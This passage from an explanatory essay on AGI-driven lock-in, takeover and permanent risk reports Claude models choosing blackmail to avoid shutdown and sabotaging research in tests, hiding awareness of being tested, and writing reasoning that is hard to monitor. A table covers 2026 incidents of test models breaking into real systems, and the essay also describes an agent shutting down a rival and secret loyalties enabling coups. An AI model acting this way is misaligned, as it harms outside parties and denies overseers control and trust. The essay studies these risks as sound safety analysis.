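These remedies would raise a moral problem if the AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own. A copy of the original mind might be run to answer one question and then deleted, and each reset would erase what a system had learned and how it had changed since the last one. The testing could be worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman illustrate how well someone could understand a mind they can copy at will by imagining testers who hold thousands of conversations with copies of a digital human. Some copies would be under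 severe stress or on drugs, and others would spend years in artificial environments. An institution that treated minds this way for a million years could cause an enormous amount of suffering even if it completely fulfilled its founders' goal.

### Disasters and enemies

An institution run by AI would survive natural disasters better than human civilisation. Biological pathogens cannot infect computers. After a large eruption or asteroid impact, machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Computer viruses might in principle evolve by themselves, as biological ones do, but error correction would remove nearly all the copying errors that evolution depends on.

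The institution could guard against hostile people by producing more loyal AI systems than there are humans. In the extreme case, an AI system would watch each person constantly. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost about seven times world GDP. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and AGI could make the world far richer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

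### Will competition ever end?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has written a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he concedes that his case for lasting stability was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he is far from confident in it. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' inability to see everything that happens in their territory. Governments might also lose interest in reform once little was left to improve. But he sees no particular reason why technology would end competition between societies, which could still attack or threaten one another.

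Robin Hanson criticised Karnofsky's essays on this point. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson expects competition to continue and the population to grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive. Karnofsky replies that this future would also be predictable in the ways that matter. He thinks the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings would probably end up with most of the galaxy, without any government having chosen that outcome.

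Whether competition erodes values depends on how many resources it takes to act on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources and power whatever their ultimate goals are, in which case competition would hardly favour one set of values over another. An AI that wants to honour a religion could design factories just as well as one that wants to build as many factories as possible. But it would also devote some of its resources to the religion. Suppose two societies start out equal, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1% because it devotes more resources to its citizens' happiness. After 700 years, the faster-growing society is about 1,000 times as large. The smaller one can keep its values only if the larger one cannot use its size to take over.

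Competition might end in three ways. Whoever automates research first could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take control of the Earth. The major powers could agree to divide up space and never trespass, perhaps with some way to enforce it. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky treats all three as real possibilities, without saying any is likely. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution when it discusses rebels and rivals, so it answers Hanson only for worlds where competition has already ended.

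Hanson's worry that governments decay without rivals would apply even in such a world. Resetting AI officials could keep them from becoming lazy or corrupt, but rules and procedures might still pile up until the institution could no longer respond to an emergency. Simplifying the rules would mean reinterpreting them, which would create another chance for the goal to change.

### How stable are the values of today's models?

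The least certain part of the argument is whether AI systems can keep the right goals in new situations, and experiments on current models provide some early evidence about this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases, averaged over blackmail and two other kinds of misconduct.

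Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A far smaller set of quite different examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well. The model trained on the smaller set also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, so learning the reasons behind good behaviour helped it more in unfamiliar situations than learning the right actions.

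Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether such values survive more training. Some models were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and they kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. But this later training was meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction. An institution would need values that survive experiences that push against them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Claude's good behaviour also depended partly on its name. In one test, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

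Earlier training can determine what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they first studied different descriptions of their intended values. The founders of an institution might use this to control how its AI systems interpret future experience. However, two systems can also end up with different goals after seeing the same evidence, so shared experience would not guarantee agreement.

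The overall record is less encouraging than the best experiments. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A lasting institution would also depend on interpretability to find a disloyal AI that no test could expose. But the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

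Reading models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

However, tools that read part of a model's internal activity are improving. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI module to describe a model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information in the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this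 in its output. Testers of a lasting institution would need to know about such cases. Lindsey thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. After studying one open model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals he examined have one main function, which would make networks much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doesn't see it as a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

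Controlling which ideas an AI has access to could also be harder than it sounds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If an institution used such a method to delete a dangerous argument from its AI systems, the argument might come back.

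Perfect test results would not prove that an AI-based institution would remain stable for a million years. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Over a million years, the institution would make far more than 3 million decisions, many of them in circumstances that no tester had imagined.

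However, these results are only weak evidence against eventual stability. Companies train today's models quickly and in competition with one another, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that could choose its AI systems partly for being easy to understand, and could use many copies of an AGI to analyse every component. The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the hope of establishing lasting good values soon after AGI arrives.

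### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less sure that AI systems' goals would stay stable. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

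They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, and the institution might meet a stronger alien civilisation or a physical event that nobody can now predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They would give this possibility a probability of at least 20%, and they think the case for taking it seriously is fairly robust.

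These figures are the chances that such a society would be possible once AGI exists. The chance that one will come about is lower, since people would also have to want it and agree on it. For example, if there is a 20% chance that trillion-year stability is feasible, and a 10% chance that the major powers would build such a society if they could, the chance that it happens is 2%.

A government could make itself secure for a few decades, then use what it learned to extend this to centuries, settling its values gradually along the way, without anyone having to decide on a trillion years at the start. The world's values might even stabilise without anyone planning it, if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and AI systems were easy to align and equally capable, whatever their goals.

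Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in has to keep rejecting it, while one that favours it might need only a few years to make it permanent. A society that understood this could build safeguards, but they would have to be extremely durable and might require much of the same technology as lock-in.

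## Could AGI make a bad state of the world permanent?

A society can keep rejecting lock-in only while its people control the institutions that would impose it. They could lose that control to misaligned AI systems or to a few people whose AI obeys them. They could also lose it so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the usual argument that AI might seize power combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, good or bad. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips prevents people from switching it off, because it couldn't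 make any more paperclips if they did.

People normally deal with a faulty AI system by retraining it or switching it off. A system that controlled the data centres, communications and weapons could prevent both. It could then protect its goals with the same backups and error correction that would keep an AI-based institution stable, and no foreign power would be left to intervene.

Such a takeover might still fail. If robots could not yet run power stations and chip factories, the AI would depend on human workers, who could strike or sabotage the equipment. It would also face its own alignment problem, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. But the AI would need human workers only until robots could do the work, and a successor that overthrew it would probably not hand power back to people, so humanity could lose power permanently even if no single AI held it for long.

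Researchers disagree about whether "loss of control" is permanent by definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes having no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

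### What the 2026 incidents show

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

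| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Misconfigured test environment | Used a password it found to gain administrator access to an outsider's machine, then collected more passwords |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfigured test environment | Broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and opened a database of live data |
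| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfigured test environment | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal Anthropic research model | Misconfigured test environment | Gained access to another organisation's systems |
| Several OpenAI models | Escaped an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw | Reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI |
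| Claude Mythos 5, in UK government tests | Testers deliberately allowed it | Took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |

All of these look like deviations on the Apollo scale. The software library's security systems removed the malicious package, for example, after only about an hour online. But Mythos 5 had been very persistent in publishing it. It needed an email account, which required a phone number. It tried a free number, then several ways of paying for one, and finally found an email provider that did not ask for a phone number.

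The models often misjudged where they were. Opus 4.7 was the only one of Anthropic's models to keep attacking after concluding that its surroundings were probably real. In two of its four runs, it decided that the testers had included the real company on purpose. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit eight times before it attacked the outsider's machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of the blocks of its written reasoning.

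According to the theory of instrumental convergence, an AI will gain access and resources in pursuit of almost any goal, and these models did collect passwords they weren't authorised to have. However, they had been told to break into computers as part of the exercises, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency to seek power. The models seem to have been trying to finish the task. SC Media reports that Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

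How often models behave this way depends heavily on the circumstances. It happened in 21% of the UK runs, where Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious as the four incidents with misconfigured environments. But the first stage of the scan found signs of internet access in only about 2% of those transcripts, so in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to do the same.

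Controlled experiments have produced behaviour closer to a struggle for power. *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. An AI that tampered with its successors' training data in this way might be able to pass on its goals.

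Anthropic has become less confident that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, kept the low rating and attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

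The low rating depends on what current models are like. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than testers realise. A low rating in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Outside scrutiny was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it redacted nothing.

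### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on what comes after it. Kasirzadeh notes that one of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk concerns the fate of Earth-originating intelligent life, whereas she follows Ord in defining it by the fate of humanity. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a civilisation of happy, creative AI minds, humanity would have lost everything, but Earth-originating intelligent life might have kept most of its potential.

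In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill uses this possibility to argue against people who work only on preventing extinction because they think nobody can predictably influence how good a surviving civilisation will be. He points out that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilisation. Preventing such a takeover improves the long-run future only if the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects most readers think it would be, but he sees no strong reason why someone could judge that and yet have no view on whether a future under American dominance would be better than one under Chinese dominance.

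He makes a similar point about extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are one half, another civilisation would replace humanity in three cases out of four. If the replacements were as good as humans, preventing extinction would then add only a quarter as much long-run value as it first seems to.

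There are reasons to expect an AI civilisation to be worse. AI systems might have no conscious experience, in which case nobody would benefit from anything they built. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Bostrom's phrase for such a future, a "Disneyland with no children". Even conscious systems might have goals that resulted from a training error and have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. But neither possibility is certain, so an AI takeover could range from a total loss to a future that is good for minds other than ours. In any of these cases, killing or subjugating everyone alive would be a terrible wrong.

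### Seizure of power by a small group

Solving alignment would not prevent a takeover by people whose AI does exactly what they tell it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power, like keeping it, has always required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse.

If a plot needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of cooperating, all ten will cooperate only about 11% of the time. If copies of a single AI system hold those ten posts, they will probably all cooperate or all refuse, so the chance that all ten cooperate could be 80%.

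Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state or general could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law.
- Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems. A military robot might pass every security test and then, once the army had deployed it, take orders from that person.
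- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

The same systems could then keep the group in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin with an AI that closely imitates his personality, so that copies of it could fill every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. A regime that could design its future citizens could also create people who sincerely supported it, so it might not need to watch them. MacAskill also worries that people who seize total power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, which makes extremely bad outcomes more likely.

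An AI system might refuse to take part in a plot. Since copies behave alike, if a system reliably rejected unlawful orders, every copy would refuse and the plot would fail. There are early signs of such independence. @IT reports that Mythos 5 sometimes refused tasks that it judged unethical even though it had permission to do them. This concerns Anthropic because it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. The people who design military AI would also have to decide which orders it should refuse, and they might be involved in the plot.

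For now, a coup needs human helpers, because armies and governments consist mostly of people. The danger grows as AI replaces them. Plotters would also have to trust their AI completely, because their plan is to do without the human staff who could check it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, they would have carried out an AI takeover by mistake. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and make things worse for everyone.

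A regime that took power in one country through a coup would still have to dominate other countries or defend its territory indefinitely to decide the world's future. It would be in a good position to do either if it controlled the leading AI projects.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control without a rebellion or a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Citizens influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying to because a country needs their work and taxes. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

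If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, this influence might disappear in stages:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, and those that hold out lose to their competitors. People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change.
2. As wages shrink, consumers have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what people want.
3. States raise most of their taxes from AI companies and employ AI police and officials, so they have less need of their citizens' support.
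4. AI systems produce and spread more of the culture. Ideologies that destroyed their followers used to die out with them, but an ideology that AI systems keep spreading would not.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, rich AI companies can pay for lobbying and advertising against the laws that would restrain them.

The third stage has partial precedents. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states funded by taxes. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments had to invest in educating their citizens, which helped both countries become democracies within two generations.

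Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Shares in AI companies may not protect people either. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people and AI systems each direct half of the economy's spending. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 10%, after 50 years people will spend over four times as much but direct less than 4% of the total. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live.

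Relative disempowerment could be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little influence over the states around them. Even pleasant disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost the ability to decide what most resources are for. People might be unable to regain it, because strikes would be useless if nobody needed human workers, and AI police could prevent an uprising.

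This argument rests mostly on incentives and analogies. Wages have stayed stable as a share of GDP, which suggests that people can remain economically important through great technological change. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could replace human thought almost everywhere. It has not yet done so. They give no probability themselves, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result.

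Kasirzadeh's "accumulative hypothesis" also involves gradual change, but here smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, false information has ruined public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems might be manageable separately, but each makes the others harder to handle.

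A collapse could become permanent without AGI. Kasirzadeh supports this claim with examples of small failures that spread, such as a blackout across a large area after one power station fails. But engineers eventually restore power, so these examples explain how a collapse could be sudden better than they explain why it would be permanent. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the collapse might make it permanent.

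Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

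His objection shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Countries may differ, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that one that refuses to replace people with AI may fall behind the rest. A strike works only while employers still need the strikers, so people have the most power to resist before the danger is obvious. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI may itself provoke serious conflict, in which case resistance might come early enough. But such conflict could also give governments a reason to tighten their control.

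### From ten years to forever

Any of these outcomes might be temporary. The rest of MacAskill's essay is about how people living today could have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He suggests three mechanisms for this besides the AI-run institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Immortality is one way a bad state of the world could become permanent. If medicine could stop ageing, or if rulers could continue as digital minds, those who held power during the transition to AGI might hold it for as long as civilisation lasted. They would also have a stronger selfish reason than mortal rulers to make their power permanent, because they would expect to be alive to benefit from it.

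The design of new beings could also make a bad state permanent. Children have never inherited their parents' values exactly, and some moral progress may depend on this. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A society could then make its current moral views permanent without a dictator. If people in 1800 could have done this, many of them might have made their descendants firm believers in slavery.

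People might also modify their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith, so that no evidence would change his mind. Some changes would remove any desire to undo them, for example if someone chose to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire. Social pressure could spread such changes well beyond extremists, if people had to prove their loyalty by making their opinions permanent.

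None of this technology needs to exist when a regime takes power. Suppose a new world government can probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time it finds a way to secure the next 20, and during those 20 it finds a way to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". These three stages last 70 years. If the stages kept doubling in length, ten would together last about 10,000 years and seventeen about 1.3 million.

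The regime's prospects depend on how the chance of losing power changes from one stage to the next.

| Chance of losing power in each stage | Still in power after 70 years | Still in power after 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 73% | 17% |
| 10% at first, then halving each stage | 83% | 81% |

Even the second row assumes that the regime becomes steadily more secure, because a 10% risk over 40 years is a much lower annual risk than 10% over ten years. If the annual risk never fell, the regime would eventually lose power, just as humanity would eventually suffer a catastrophe if existential risk stayed constant.

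MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach "escape velocity", where values last long enough for later technology to make them permanent. The framers of the US constitution got some of their liberal values to last for over 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into lasting institutions, the framers would have shaped the far future without having any of the technology that made their influence permanent. This example also shows that the values that last could be good.

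### How much of the future might this century decide?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. Suppose they score between 0 and 100 and typically lie about 30 points from the average, giving a variance of 900. If a fifty-fifty contest between two coalitions to dominate the world raised or lowered the expected score by about 17 points, the variance would fall by a third, to about 600.

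The figure is his judgement rather than a calculation from a model. It depends partly on AGI arriving in time. He cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years at over 1 in 3. He expects such an explosion to concentrate power, make very long lives possible and open up space, where the first settlers might keep whatever they claimed. He also assumes that some people will try to use these opportunities. He is not confident that all this will happen, and someone who doubts any step could reasonably choose a much smaller figure.

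One objection is that history has always been in flux, so the effects of today's choices should fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always comes to rest. This analogy shows only that flux can end. The ball stops because of friction, so he also needs reasons why history would slow down. His reasons are largely the changes that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, such as an end to ageing, to disruptive inventions and to foreign rivalry.

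The end of rivalry is the least certain of these, and Hanson expects competition to continue. A reader of the summary suggests that if several immortal powers with conflicting values kept fighting, natural selection might leave the future no more settled than the course of evolution. However, an event can have permanent effects even if the world keeps changing. The far future could depend on which country became dominant, even if that country's government changed beyond recognition over the centuries.

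Wanting permanent power also doesn't guarantee keeping it. MacAskill lists historical purges to show that rulers try to entrench their values, but several of the attempts he lists failed quickly. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. The Khmer Rouge tried to abolish religion in Cambodia and lost power less than four years after taking it.

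The purges destroyed alternatives more reliably than they preserved the regimes that carried them out. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It never returned, but less than two centuries later the Reformation broke the Catholic Church's hold on western Europe. A regime that used AI to wipe out a people or a way of life could likewise do permanent harm and then fall.

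AGI could make it much easier for rulers to keep power, but they would first have to stay in power through the early years, while they still depended on people who could refuse orders. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce new weapons and highly persuasive ideologies. These would give rulers a reason to tighten their control and give their opponents new ways to remove them.

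## Could AGI add dangers that never go away?

A world that avoids both AI takeover and dictatorship might still never become safe. Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high mostly blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless humanity soon learns to manage it. He leaves aside whether AI could manage the risk, because he considers the question too difficult for one paper.

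If AGI eliminated the risk from pandemics but added another risk of the same size, long-run survival would be no more likely than before. Under the survival formula, the most important factor is whether the new danger ever ends.

### A century of inventions in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in under ten years, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, comes from a simple model used in growth economics. Technology improves at a rate proportional to

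S⁰·⁷⁵ / A²·⁴,

where S is the amount of research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. Doubling research effort raises the pace by only about 68%, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A²·⁴ reflects the fact that people find the easy ideas first. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold, while progress stayed at roughly the same speed.

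To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5⁰·⁷⁵ is about 10. To keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, ten times the historical rate. After a decade, it would be about 620 times its original level.

AI could supply far more than that. In 2025 the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times more AI researchers each year than the year before. The conservative scenario begins when AI does as much research as all human scientists, and it assumes that training runs can no longer get bigger. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces over 300 years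 of progress.

To allow for slow experiments and limited laboratory equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, and that fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. But a century of progress mostly in mathematics and software would bring fewer new weapons and defences than the last century did.

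The result also depends on the form of the model. In a footnote, they consider a model suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then speeds up progress only slightly more than tenfold, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which is far below tenfold, and experiments in AI development are unusually quick.

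If the forecast is right, some of the new weapons could be extremely destructive. An armed drone the size of a large beetle takes up about 16 cubic centimetres, so ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A government or company could build them in secret. Robots that build more robots and factories could also make many more of the weapons that already exist. Ord's low estimate of the risk from nuclear war rests partly on the size of current arsenals, so it would not apply to a world with a thousand times as many warheads.

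Growth itself could become dangerous. Human energy use is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If fusion power grew until it produced half as much energy as that sunlight, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even with no greenhouse gases. Energy use would have to double about 12 times to reach that level. In one example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories double in number every two and a half years. At that rate, industry would reach that level in about 31 years.

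MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of catastrophe to rise for many years, but do not argue that it would stay high for ever. Richer societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety, and a world that invents faster runs out of important inventions sooner. Even then, someone could use any weapon that still had no defence.

### Every later AI has to be safe too

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive powerful AI for several thousand years. Scientists might never manage to build systems powerful enough to be a threat. Humanity might ban them. The systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity.

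Someone who gives each possibility a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 6.25%. That chance rises to 66% if they give each possibility 10%, and falls to 0.01% if they give each 90%. But a ban or a detection system has to keep working, so its chance of success depends on how long humanity needs it. If a ban never becomes more secure and has a 50% chance of lasting 3,000 years, it has only about a 10% chance of lasting 10,000.

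Governments would have to decide what to ban. They could allow existing systems and forbid anything more powerful, but the boundary would be vague. Banning all machine learning would be clearer, and the most radical ban would outlaw programming languages. People would also be tempted to break any ban, because whoever builds the forbidden system gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk. Stopping AI development also becomes harder as the economy depends more on AI.

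A large accident might lead people to accept a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues add that none of their examples of successful restraint has lasted a thousand years.

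Cappelen and colleagues' argument implies that safety research could make a later catastrophe more likely by preventing smaller accidents that might have led to a ban. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that can destroy a small city. A safety device stops it, so nobody feels any need for a ban. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They accept that people should often prevent accidents anyway, since a single accident may hardly change the chance of a ban. They suggest that researchers also prepare to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

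All of these precedents depended on human governments and public opinion. A ban enforced by aligned AI, like the treaties MacAskill describes, might last much longer. Humanity would then depend on those systems, and on being able to detect whether any of them had gone wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that detection could work for thousands of years. Human supervisors miss things and shutdown switches fail, so some risk always remains. AI could help improve the safeguards, but they expect safety to fall behind whenever AI gains an ability that existing safeguards do not cover. Success would also encourage developers to take more risks. Once a system has proved safe, they have a reason to build a stronger one or to give up a little control for a lot more power.

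Suppose AI gains a new dangerous ability every ten years, and each one carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe before safeguards catch up. Humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving 3,000 years and practically no chance of surviving a million. But if AI has only 500 dangerous abilities left to gain, it will gain the last one after 5,000 years, and humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 61%.

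The total risk also depends on whether AI systems fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an alignment method has a hidden flaw, and that otherwise it works on every system. A thousand systems built with it would carry a total risk of 5%. If each system instead had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand of them would make one virtually certain. A method that works on today's systems could still fail on much more capable ones, so continuing to build stronger AI keeps adding new risks. The case for permanent danger is much weaker if the world is able to stop building it.

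### Competition for growth and power

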